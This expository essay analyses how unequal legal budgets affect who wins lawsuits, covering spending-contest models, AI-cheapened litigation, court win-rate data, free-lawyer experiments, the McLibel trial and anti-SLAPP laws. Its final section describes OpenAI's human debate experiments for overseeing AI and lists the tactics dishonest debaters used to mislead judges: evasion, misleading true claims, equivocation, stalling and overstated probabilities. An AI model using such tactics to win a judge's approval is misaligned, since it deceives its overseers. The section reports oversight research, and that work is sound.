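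### A hard budget limit

De Mot and Faure add a limit on what the plaintiff can spend. Suppose the honest side has only *B* dollars, less than it would like to use. It spends them all, and the dishonest side chooses its best response. The honest side's chance of winning becomes

√(*mBc*₂/(*c*₁*J*)).

Because of the square root, cutting the budget to a quarter halves the chance of winning. The table shows the effect when *m* = 3 and $100,000 is at stake.

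| Honest side's budget | Chance of winning if both pay the same price per hour | Chance if the honest side pays four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% | 43% |
| $12,000 | 60% | 30% |
| $3,000 | 30% | 15% |

With a $3,000 budget, the side with the stronger case loses more often than it wins, even at equal prices. This is exhaustion in the full sense, because a bigger budget would change the likely verdict. In the bottom-right case, the dishonest side spends $12,750, more than four times its opponent's budget.

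The formula probably overstates poor litigants' chances, because it lets even a single dollar buy some chance of winning. Real procedures require a minimum amount of spending, for example to attend depositions or hire one medical expert. If the required steps cost $15,000, a party with $12,000 has no chance.

Limiting the honest side's budget can also raise total spending on the dispute. In a very strong case, with *m* = 9, equal prices and $100,000 at stake, each side spends $9,000 if neither has a limit, and the honest side wins nine times in ten. If the honest side has only $4,000, its chance falls to 60%, and the dishonest side raises its spending to $24,000 because it now has a realistic chance of winning. Total spending rises from $18,000 to $28,000, and the verdict is less reliable. De Mot and Faure find this pattern in strong claims and conclude that outside investors who fund a plaintiff's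 case can sometimes reduce total spending.

### When AI makes legal work cheaper

AI's most obvious effect is to lower the cost of writing a claim. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) gives a formula for when someone without a lawyer will file one. A claim is worth filing when its value is at least (1 − *s*)*d*/*π*, where *d* is the cost of drafting it, *s* is the share of that cost AI removes, and *π* is the chance of success. If drafting costs $2,000 and the chance of success is 20%, the claim must be worth at least $10,000 without AI. If AI removes three-quarters of the drafting cost, $2,500 is enough.

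Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, finds that the share of US federal civil suits brought by plaintiffs without lawyers, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. The total number of suits in the same data grew by only about 3%. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, find the increase concentrated in types of case that need formulaic documents, as one would expect if cheaper drafting was responsible. Courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of others. These findings don't prove that AI caused the rise, and a dismissed complaint may be either a nuisance suit or a valid claim argued badly.

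In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the cost of defending a suit matters as much as the cost of filing one. If AI cut every cost in the nuisance example by 90%, filing would cost $2.50 and a defense $20. The suit would still be profitable, but it would bring in at most $20. Claims too small to justify a $25 filing would also become profitable, so the model predicts more nuisance suits for smaller sums.

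The same 90% cut protects a plaintiff with a valid claim only if a rule or a judge limits the number of document demands. Answering the demand that made the plaintiff give up would now cost $70 and the trial $30, so the claim would be worth pursuing again. But each demand would now cost the defendant $5, and thirteen of them, for $65 in all, would make the plaintiff give up again.

In Schwartz and Wickelgren's example, the result depends on whose costs AI reduces. If AI halved both sides' costs, the plaintiff with the claim worth 200 could settle for 30 instead of dropping it. If it halved only the defendant's costs, the plaintiff would still get nothing.

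The spending contest gives the most pessimistic answer. Only the ratio of *c*₁ to *c*₂ affects the result, so if AI makes both sides' work ten times cheaper, the honest side in the main example still wins three times in seven. Each side still spends about $24,500 but does ten times as much work, so the judge has far more to read. A fixed budget doesn't help either, because the formula for that case uses the same ratio. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, likewise argue that AI won't by default get people the legal results they want for less money. Lawfare, which published their report, lists an arms race between litigants as one of the reasons. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, adds that cheaper litigation gives the parties less reason to settle, and expects the clearest rise in lawsuits over injuries and accidents, where there is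 usually no contract to prevent a dispute.

Cheaper work does help a party that can't afford the minimum cost of a lawsuit. If the required steps fell from $15,000 to $1,500, the party with $12,000 could take part. AI can also help the honest side if it narrows the gap between the two sides' hourly costs. In the main example, lowering the honest side's hourly cost to match its opponent's would raise its chance of winning from 43% to 75%.

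In Katz's general model, when both sides' costs fall together, the side whose extra work loses value more slowly gains. An honest side may run out of useful true things to say, while a dishonest side can keep inventing plausible objections. If so, AI that cut both sides' costs equally would help the dishonest side.

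## What court data show about unequal resources

The spending models predict that a litigant with a strong case but little money will often lose. This is hard to check because court records rarely show how much each side spent and can't show who deserved to win. Most researchers have instead compared how often companies, individuals and other types of litigants win. A few have run experiments that offer lawyers to randomly chosen people.

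### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides litigants into repeat players, who go to court often, and one-shotters, who seldom do. An insurance company is a repeat player, and a driver who sues it after a crash is a one-shotter. The company usually has more money, but Galanter argued that its experience matters too. It knows the court staff and can prepare a new case cheaply because it has handled many like it. It can also take more risks because losing one case does it little harm, so it can settle the cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to set a good one. The driver has only one case and may not be able to risk losing it.

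Some of these advantages don't depend on spending. Galanter cites a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court, where clerks helped landlords fill in forms. The court waited about 45 minutes for a late landlord before dismissing the case, but it gave late tenants no such allowance until the researchers asked about it.

Cost and delay also create advantages, mostly for the side that already has the money. Courts have far more cases than they can fully hear, and waiting reduces the value of an award and makes a lawsuit more expensive to continue. In one court, injury victims who gave up a jury trial could go ahead of those waiting for one, but they recovered about 20% less than juries awarded in comparable cases.

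Galanter also cites evidence that car insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones. An insurer may overpay a small claim because fighting it would cost more, as in the nuisance suit model. A badly injured person may accept too little to avoid the delay and the risk of getting nothing.

### Who wins on appeal

Galanter called his essay speculative. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) tested part of it on 5,904 decisions by the supreme courts of 16 states, taken from every fifth year between 1870 and 1970. The decisions seldom mentioned how rich the litigants were, so the researchers assumed, for example, that a company was stronger than an individual and a state government stronger than a company.

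Appeals courts usually uphold the earlier ruling, so a party's win rate depends heavily on how often it brought the appeal. To correct for this, Wheeler and colleagues calculated each party's net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that it wins minus the share that its opponents win when they appeal against it. Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points for the stronger side. The advantage was 9.3 points in disputes between landlords and tenants, creditors and debtors, or employers and workers. Business organizations in general had an advantage of only 1.8 points over individuals, but railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers, which the researchers assumed to be richer, had an advantage of 5.2 points.

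Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, found much wider gaps in the federal appeals courts, using a random sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988.

| Litigant | Won when it appealed | Opponents won when they appealed | Net advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
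| Federal government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

In cases between the two, businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points over individuals, while the federal government had one of 34.5.

The government's success is weak evidence about the effect of money, because the government is also very selective about which cases it appeals. Galanter cites figures showing that it took only a tenth of its eligible defeats to the U.S. Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. People convicted of crimes will appeal even weak cases. Songer and colleagues found that stronger parties still did better after controlling for criminal cases and the judges' politics. But the researchers had no measure of the cases' merit, so the stronger parties may have brought better cases.

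Litigants with more resources don't do better in every court. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* compares ten kinds of litigants before the U.S. Supreme Court and finds that the results didn't consistently favor those with more resources. Poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments. In the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals did better than businesses or the government.

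Studies of lawyers show more directly what money buys. Songer and Bowie, using federal appeals data and interviews with more than 60 judges, found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently add to their success. But Samaha and Heise, in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, found that big law firms and large legal teams did no better on appeal, other things being equal. Both findings could be right if skill matters more than the number of lawyers. In that case, extra money would stop helping once a party had hired one good advocate.

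### Cases that never reach a verdict

Even a complete record of verdicts would miss most of the people who gave up because of cost. Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims against a company. The expense deters 700 of them from suing, 280 settle, and 20 go to trial, where 10 win. If free lawyers allowed all 1,000 to sue, and the extra claims settled, went to trial and succeeded at the same rates as the others, plaintiffs would still win half of the trials, even though 700 more people had sued.

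Settlements hide the problem too. If someone with a valid $100,000 claim accepts $20,000 because a trial is too expensive, the case counts as neither a win nor a loss.

The cases that reach trial are also unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides can see who will win, they settle to save the cost of a trial, which leaves mostly close cases. In the simplest version of their model, plaintiffs win half of all trials, however strong the typical claim is. Wheeler and colleagues raise the possibility that appeals are selected in the same way, so the small advantage they found doesn't show that money has a small effect on disputes in general.

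In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber (1996) looked at an earlier stage, the decision to sue. They cite studies showing that fewer than one in ten victims of medical malpractice or defective products take any legal action. Lawyers' fees are one reason, but many people also dislike confrontation or find a lawsuit too stressful.

They then examined 218,120 suits filed in federal courts between 1986 and 1994, mostly over contracts and property. They left out personal injury suits because companies rarely bring them. Fewer than 4% of the resolved suits ended in a trial verdict. Among suits with a recorded winner, individual plaintiffs won 60.8% and corporate plaintiffs 83.6%. Corporations that sued individuals won more than 90% of the time, while individuals who sued corporations won half the time.

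Eisenberg and Farber offer an explanation for corporations' higher win rate that doesn't depend on their greater wealth. A company usually sues when it expects to make money. Individuals vary more in their attitudes to litigation. Some hate lawsuits so much that they abandon good claims, while others enjoy a fight and pursue bad ones. Those who enjoy a fight are more likely to sue, so individual plaintiffs would lose more often even if money had no effect on the verdict.

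This can't be the whole explanation, because individuals also did worse as defendants, and defendants don't choose to be in court. Weaker lawyers could account for both results. The data on winners are also poor, because the records don't show who won about three-quarters of the suits that ended without a trial.

Eisenberg and Farber's data on timing are more useful for detecting exhaustion. If companies routinely dragged out suits to wear individuals down, those suits should take longer, but suits by individuals reached a trial verdict about 30% sooner than suits by corporations. Cases against corporations took slightly longer to settle than cases against individuals, but not significantly longer to reach a verdict. This is only weak evidence against routine stalling, because a plaintiff who ran out of money before trial would not appear in the verdict figures.

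Selection also complicates a recent survey of legal challenges to decisions by algorithms, such as refusals of credit or housing. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 of these challenges. Of the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they could get at least some evidence about how the system worked, but in only one of 11 when they could not. Stewart attributes this gap largely to selection, because challengers with stronger cases may be the ones who obtain evidence and come to public notice.

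### Experiments with free lawyers

An experiment can avoid much of this problem by offering lawyers at random, so that people with and without the offer have equally strong cases on average. Housing courts are a good place for such an experiment. The United States guarantees poor people a lawyer in criminal cases but, unlike other wealthy democracies, not in civil ones (Princeton University, 2022). By one estimate, 98% of landlords and 12% of tenants in New York's housing court had a lawyer in the early 1990s.

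Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, recruited low-income tenants who faced eviction over unpaid rent from the line at the clerk's office in Manhattan. After a lawyer interviewed each tenant, a research assistant handed over a sealed envelope with the tenant's random assignment. The program offered lawyers to 134 tenants and sent another 134 back to their places in line. The judges didn't know who was in the study.

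Courts ruled against 32% of the tenants who were offered lawyers and 52% of those who were not. Of the tenants offered lawyers, 16% missed court or otherwise defaulted, compared with 28% of the others.

These figures understate the effect of having a lawyer, because only 56% of the tenants offered one got one, while 4% of those not offered one found their own. The offer therefore raised the share of tenants with lawyers by 52 percentage points and lowered the share who lost by 20. If the offer helped only by providing lawyers, having a lawyer reduced a tenant's chance of losing by about 20/52, or 38 percentage points.

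The effect is large, especially since the court had assigned judges with a reputation for fairness and for helping people without lawyers. But the experiment didn't measure whether the right side won. A lawyer may win the case for a tenant who has a good defense, or get a better deal for one who simply owes the rent. Cases in the group offered lawyers also took longer (111 days, compared with 82), and a landlord who isn't receiving rent may make concessions to avoid the delay. However, tenants in that group were less than half as likely to have a case reopened by a motion after judgment.

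James Greiner and colleagues later ran two trials in Massachusetts. In one, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. The other trial found no clear benefit. In both, the comparison group could get limited legal help, so the trials tested how much full representation added to that help. The limited help may have been enough in the second trial. *How a program in NYC made a 'huge difference' for poor tenants* (2022) calls the Massachusetts findings mixed and notes that the trials involved few tenants.

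Larger studies have since looked at New York City's program that provides free lawyers to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* uses data from 2016 to 2019 and finds that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession of the home. The city introduced the program gradually, by zip code, and *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions* uses the staggered timing to estimate that the program reduced evictions by 23 percentage points. Neither study is a randomized trial, but their results agree with those of the Manhattan experiment.

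Lawsuits funded by outside investors could provide another test of whether money affects who wins. But these investors look for claims likely to succeed, so the plaintiffs they back should win more often even if the funding makes no difference. A clean test would require funding to be assigned at random, which investors have no reason to do.

### Disadvantage and deliberate exhaustion

The New York experiment is good evidence that tenants lose when they can't afford a lawyer, but not that landlords set out to exhaust their resources. Most of the tenants had no lawyer from the start, so a landlord didn't need to run up their costs.

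Court statistics are a poor way to detect deliberate exhaustion. Eisenberg and Farber suggest that a company might take a case to trial to drain an individual's resources, which would increase the number of trials. But if the individual runs out of money and quits first, there are fewer trials. They write that the net effect is difficult to work out without a model.

Appeals raise a similar difficulty. Wheeler and colleagues note that the loser of a trial may appeal just to impose more delay and expense on the winner. They counted a failed appeal as a defeat for the appellant, even though the delay might have been profitable. They also point out that poor litigants can use this tactic, since a small debtor who fights a valid claim can often persuade a rich creditor to settle for less.

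The best evidence of intent therefore comes from documents in individual disputes, such as the Reynolds memo about making a smoker's lawyer spend all his money. These documents prove that some litigants deliberately try to exhaust their opponents' resources, but they don't show how many do. *The Cost of Suing Business* (Schwartz, 2016) cites other legal scholars who complain that nobody systematically collects data on how often litigants use abusive tactics.

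Lawsuits as expensive as the cigarette cases are rare in federal court. In 2009 Emery Lee and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed lawyers about recently closed civil cases. The median cost, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. But the survey covered only cases that somebody could afford to file, and a plaintiff who spent $15,000 to bring a valid $10,000 claim would lose money.

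Companies say that lawsuits exhaust them too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has told the Supreme Court that class actions, which combine many people's claims in one suit, force companies to settle even meritless claims. Schwartz finds little support for this. If companies were settling to avoid the cost of discovery, they should do so soon after a judge allows the claims to proceed together, but they generally wait, often until after discovery. Class actions also settle and go to trial at about the same rates as other suits.

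The Chamber's example doesn't depend on legal costs either. In it, a company has a 90% chance of defeating a $100 million claim, and the Chamber says a cautious company would be better off settling for $9.9 million. The company's expected loss at trial is $10 million, so settling would save it money on average even if a trial cost nothing.

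## The McLibel trial and laws that limit the cost of defending a claim

In September 1990 McDonald's sued five people for libel over a leaflet. Two of them, Helen Steel and David Morris, fought the company for nine and a half years with almost no money. A human rights court later ruled that the gap between the two sides' legal resources had made the trial unfair. Some laws now try to limit the cost of defending such suits by ending weak ones early or by making the party that sued pay the defendant's legal costs.

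### McDonald's against Steel and Morris

The leaflet came from London Greenpeace, a small campaign group with no connection to Greenpeace International. It blamed McDonald's for, among other things, starvation in poor countries, rainforest destruction, cruelty to animals and food that causes cancer and heart disease. McDonald's hired seven private investigators to attend the group's meetings and find out who was responsible. Three of the five people it sued apologized, and the company dropped its claims against them.

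Steel and Morris refused to apologize. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), describes Steel as a part-time bar worker who earned about £65 a week and Morris as an unemployed single father. They could not get legal aid because it did not cover libel. Donors gave them about £40,000 and volunteer lawyers occasionally helped, but Steel and Morris mostly represented themselves. McDonald's had a team of libel specialists and spent an estimated £10 million.

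English law also made the leaflet much harder to defend than to write. Courts presumed that a damaging statement was false, so Steel and Morris had to prove each allegation true. The trial ran from June 1994 to December 1996 and took 313 days in court, which made it the longest in English history at the time. The judge heard 130 witnesses and received about 40,000 pages of documents.

Lack of money hurt the defendants. A transcript of each day's evidence cost £750. McDonald's gave them free copies for the first year, then stopped because the defendants would not promise to use the transcripts only for the trial. After that they bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks late, which made it harder to question witnesses about earlier testimony. Because they lacked time and legal advice, they dropped six of their seven arguments during one appeal, wrongly believing they could raise them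 again later.

In June 1997, the judge found it true that McDonald's exploited children through its advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals used for its food. He found the allegations about starvation, rainforests and food poisoning false, and awarded the company £60,000. In 1999, an appeals court also accepted the claim about heart disease and cut the damages to £40,000. McDonald's had not tried to collect the money by the time of the human rights ruling.

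A British minister told the House of Lords that McDonald's had spent £10 million to win £40,000 (Hansard, 2005). In the spending contest model, neither side spends more than a quarter of what it has at stake. By that model, spending £10 million made sense only if McDonald's valued winning at £40 million or more, presumably because of its reputation.

Steel and Morris took the British government to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in February 2005 that the trial had violated their rights to a fair hearing and to free expression. The court held that governments don't have to make the two sides fully equal, but that each side needs a reasonable chance to present its case without a "substantial disadvantage". The government objected that the judges had been patient with the pair, who had proved many of their points, and that taxpayers should not have to match McDonald's budget.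 The court replied that patience and occasional help from volunteers could not replace an experienced lawyer in a case this complex. It also attributed some of the trial's length to the defendants' inexperience.

The ruling probably helps defendants only in extreme cases. The same court had rejected a similar complaint from a journalist whose libel trial concerned one main allegation and lasted just over two weeks. The court also accepted that large companies may sue their critics and that critics may have to prove what they say.

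McLibel is an imperfect example of exhaustion, because Steel and Morris never gave up and part of the leaflet was false. They argued that money for expert witnesses would have let them prove more of the leaflet's claims, but the court did not decide whether lawyers would have changed the verdict. The apologies from the other three people may be better evidence that the prospect of a long trial silences critics, though those three may have had other reasons to apologize.

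### Remedies against SLAPPs

A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a suit brought to silence criticism through the cost of defending the case. Borg-Barthet and Farrington, in *The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive*, use a broader definition that includes abusive suits with this effect, whatever their purpose. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing 48 abusive legal actions when she was murdered in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive*. A SLAPP plaintiff wants silence rather than the settlement sought in a nuisance suit, and may be willing to spend far more than any court would award.

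California passed an early law against SLAPPs, section 425.16 of its Code of Civil Procedure, in 1992. The European Union followed in 2024 with Directive 2024/1069, which covers civil suits with cross-border implications, as eucrim's *Spotlight Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* explains. These laws draw on five main remedies, which differ in when they help and who has to pay first.

| Remedy | Whose burden it limits | When it applies | Who pays first |
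|---|---|---|---|
| Early dismissal | The defendant's | Soon after the suit begins | The defendant, to ask for it |
| Pause on discovery | Mostly the defendant's | Until the judge rules on dismissal | Neither side pays for discovery yet |
| Fee shifting | The winner's | After a ruling | Each side pays its own lawyers |
| Security for costs | The defendant's, if the defendant wins | Early in the suit | The plaintiff, who provides a guarantee |
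| Penalties | Future defendants', through deterrence | After a finding of abuse | The defendant, to fight the suit |

In California, a defendant normally has 60 days after receiving the complaint to ask for early dismissal. The defendant must show that the suit is about speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show, with evidence, a probability of winning. The EU directive sets a lower bar for plaintiffs, since it provides for early dismissal only of "manifestly unfounded" claims.

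In California, asking for dismissal also pauses discovery until the judge rules, except for any discovery the judge specifically allows. This protects defendants at the stage where the cigarette makers imposed much of their opponents' costs. The directive has no similar pause, but it requires courts to handle requests for dismissal quickly, and European courts generally order much less discovery.

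Suppose a critic would have to pay $200,000 to defend a suit through trial, while asking for dismissal costs $20,000 and succeeds nine times in ten. Asking for dismissal first lowers the critic's expected cost from $200,000 to $40,000, which is $20,000 for the request plus a one-in-ten chance of paying $200,000 for the trial. If the plaintiff also has to repay the $20,000 when the request succeeds, the expected cost falls to $22,000.

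The critic still needs $20,000 at the start, or a lawyer who will wait for payment. Fee shifting makes such a lawyer easier to find. California's rule favors defendants. A defendant who wins dismissal recovers legal fees, but a plaintiff who defeats the request to dismiss recovers them only if the request was frivolous or meant to cause delay. Under the directive, courts can make a plaintiff who brings an abusive suit pay the defendant's full legal costs, unless they are excessive.

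Security for costs protects a winning defendant from a plaintiff that cannot or will not pay, such as a company with no assets. It works somewhat like the bonds in blockchain disputes, but the defendant normally can't use the money before winning, so it doesn't help pay legal bills during the case.

Penalties have to be large to deter a rich plaintiff. If silencing a critic is worth $1 million to a company, and only one abusive suit in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty must exceed $10 million to make suing unprofitable on average, before counting the company's other costs.

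Early dismissal would probably not have saved Steel and Morris, because several of the leaflet's allegations were false and McDonald's claim was therefore not manifestly unfounded. The remedy works best when a judge can recognize a bad claim with little effort. It does little for a defendant facing a ruinously expensive suit over a partly valid claim.

### The European directive so far

Denmark has opted out of this area of EU law, so the directive binds 26 of the 27 member states. They had until May 7, 2026 to put it into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists seven that had final laws or decrees by that date: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Agence Europe put the number at zero in its headline. Its report relied on a letter in which six press organizations called the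 implementation "alarming and incomplete", so it may have counted states that fully complied instead of states with final laws.

On July 15 the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, for not reporting complete measures to implement the anti-SLAPP directive, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). The Commission did not pursue the other 12 countries, though this doesn't prove that their laws are adequate. Spain still hadn't finished implementing the directive in November, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026).

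Some governments have done very little. The Dutch government proposed only one change to its procedural code, on security for costs. Justin Borg-Barthet told the European Parliament in November 2026 that several countries had adopted "only minimal compliance measures", according to Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*. He also warned that separating domestic suits from cross-border ones creates legal uncertainty and could leave some victims without a good remedy.

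An early test of the directive is a dispute between Greenpeace International, based in Amsterdam, and Energy Transfer, the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace in a US federal court in 2017 over its alleged role in protests against the pipeline. After losing that case, it sued in North Dakota's state courts in 2019. In March 2025, a jury awarded it more than $650 million, which the trial court later cut to $345 million. North Dakota has no anti-SLAPP law, as Hannah Buxbaum notes in *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* (2026).

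Greenpeace calls both American cases SLAPPs. In February 2025 it sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam for its costs and other damage, relying partly on the directive. In June 2026 the Dutch court agreed to hear the case but held that the directive did not apply, because the American suits began before it took effect. In *Dutch Court Establishes Jurisdiction in the Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Case*, Van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) object that the directive contains no such exclusion and that this reading denies protection to defendants in long-running suits.

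The North Dakota Supreme Court had already ordered limits on the Dutch case. Its May 2026 ruling bars Greenpeace from pursuing claims that require a court to find that the North Dakota suit had no legal basis, but allows claims about the failed federal suit. Greenpeace (2026) says it will appeal the American verdict after failing to get a new trial.

The case has not settled whether Energy Transfer's suits were abusive. If the American verdict stands, a European court will find it hard to call the state suit unfounded. Greenpeace has to pay for a third lawsuit before it can recover anything from the first two.

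### How the protections can backfire

A rich defendant can also use early dismissal against a valid claim. Suppose a plaintiff expects to gain $30,000 by continuing to trial. The defendant asks for dismissal, which costs the plaintiff $15,000 to oppose. The defendant loses and appeals immediately, as California law allows, and the appeal costs the plaintiff another $20,000. These costs total $35,000, more than the expected gain, so a plaintiff who foresaw them would drop the claim at the start.

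The pause on discovery makes this worse when the plaintiff's best evidence is in the company's files. In 2003, California's legislature concluded that there had been a "disturbing abuse" of its anti-SLAPP law and passed section 425.17, which blocks these requests in certain suits brought in the public interest and in many suits over what companies say about their products.

Fee shifting can also help or hurt an honest litigant. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *w* the sum in dispute, *c* the litigant's own costs and *d* the opponent's. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States, fighting is worthwhile when

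*pw* > *c*.

If the loser pays for both sides, as in England, it is worthwhile when

*pw* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *d*).

In an example from *Social Justice and the Structure of the Litigation System* (Kaplan and Paldor, 2023), Liam faces a $10,000 copyright claim that he has a 70% chance of defeating. His defense would cost $8,000 and the plaintiff's case $1,000. Under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, he gives up because he would spend $8,000 to save an expected $7,000. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, he fights because his expected legal costs fall to $2,700.

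Noah faces a $1,000 debt claim that he has a 55% chance of defeating. His defense would cost $500, but the debt collector will spend $900 to look tough. Under the American rule he would fight, since $500 is less than the $550 he expects to save. Under the English rule his expected legal costs are $630, which is more than $550, so he pays the debt. A rich opponent can produce this result by spending more, because every extra dollar adds to what Noah would owe if he lost.

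Limits on discovery carry a similar risk. American federal courts require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, which means weighing its cost against its likely value. A strict judge could have used such a rule against the 292 days of depositions that the cigarette makers took in New Jersey. But the rule can also block useful evidence, because the party seeking it has to argue for its value without seeing it. Suppose producing a set of documents would cost $100,000, and the plaintiff can show only a 10% chance that they would prove a $500,000 claim. The documents look worth $50,000, so the judge refuses to order their production, even if the company knows they are decisive.

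Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe the same trap in disputes over software. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 cases where defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analyzing DNA evidence. In one refusal, a California court decided that published descriptions of the method were enough. A New Jersey court granted access after the defense pointed to FST, a program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found a design choice, not apparent from its documentation, that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

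The California refusal depended on whether the defendant needed the code, not on the cost of disclosure. AI companies have also argued that giving access would be too expensive or technically impossible, for example in copyright suits against Meta and OpenAI. Cen and colleagues suggest that courts consider substitutes. A plaintiff who can't inspect a model's internals might learn as much by querying it, if given user logs and enough computing power.

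### Letting one-time litigants cap spending

The British government's worry about matching McDonald's budget points to a weakness of legal aid. Kaplan and Paldor argue that a company protecting its reputation can respond to a subsidized opponent by spending even more. Instead of legal aid, they propose letting the weaker party impose two limits.

A fee cap limits how much the loser must repay the winner, and the poorer party sets it when the case begins. If Noah sets it at $500, his expected legal costs fall from $630 to $450, and defending himself becomes worthwhile. A spending cap limits how much each side may spend on the case. A litigant who has averaged no more than five lawsuits a year over the past three years could impose it on one who has averaged more than ten. Each pretrial motion would have its own caps, so a company could not get around them by filing many motions.

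The spending cap is for cases like Emma's. She has a 60% chance of winning $70,000 from her insurer, but the insurer will spend $60,000, and she must match it to keep her odds. Her expected award is only $42,000, so she doesn't sue. If each side could spend at most $10,000, suing would clearly be worthwhile.

Judging by the spending contest model, such a cap would improve verdicts when the dishonest side would otherwise outspend the honest side. When the dishonest side had ten times as much at stake, it spent ten times as much, which cut the honest side's chance of winning to 23%. A low enough cap would make their spending equal and restore that chance to 75%. But when the honest side's only handicap was a higher hourly cost, the two sides already spent the same amount, so a cap would make the case cheaper without improving the honest side's 43% chance.

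This matters because companies that file many lawsuits get more for their money. Kaplan and Paldor point out that a company can give its expert a template from an earlier case. Work it paid for years ago would presumably not count toward the cap. They also recognize that a company could hide spending by paying its lawyers indirectly, and they propose deterring this with sworn statements, as in class action settlements.

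They also acknowledge that limiting what people spend on their own cases may seem odd, but reply that justice should not depend on willingness to pay. They would apply the same cap to both sides to stop one-time litigants from crippling their opponents. That doesn't fully solve the problem, since the one-time litigant may be the dishonest side. If a false claim costs $200 to make and $5,000 to refute, a $200 cap prevents an honest company from refuting it.

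In the McLibel case, Steel and Morris might have capped both sides' spending at the £40,000 they raised from donors. McDonald's could not then have spent £10 million, but it might also have struggled to answer the false allegations about rainforest and starvation. The cap also would not have directly limited the two defendants' main burden, their years of unpaid work.

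## The obfuscated arguments found in OpenAI's debate experiments

In AI debate, the honest side can know that an argument is false and still be unable to find the mistake in it, even with huge resources. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people in place of AI systems. It differs from the problem of a missing witness or document in court, which more money would usually solve.

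### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who doesn't understand a subject can get correct answers from experts who do. A physicist whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson has little reason to get it right, and an AI trained on a layperson's approval would have the same problem. *Writeup* describes how they tested debate as a solution. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a wrong one. Both knew more physics than the judge. The debaters included members of the team and paid contractors.

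Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One was how the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a big air bubble inside melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, with or without a bubble. The team avoided questions that experts could answer only from observation. It had trouble with one about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happened but none of the debaters could explain why.

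The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but early debates fell well short. The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and tended to rush. But debates remained unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. For later debates, the team wanted judges who were careful but not experts, so it accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

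By August 2020 the team was also recruiting outsiders to look for flaws in its debate rules. Its post, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

### Closing the earlier loopholes

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the dishonest one often won by dodging. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead.

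The team therefore split debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. This let an honest debater pursue a single mistake until it was obvious.

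The dishonest debaters found other tactics, and Barnes and Christiano list the rules that the team added in response.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Evading questions about weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that together mislead | Debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Switching between meanings of an ambiguous word | Cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent |
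| Stalling by returning to the same question | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Slightly overstating a probability | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

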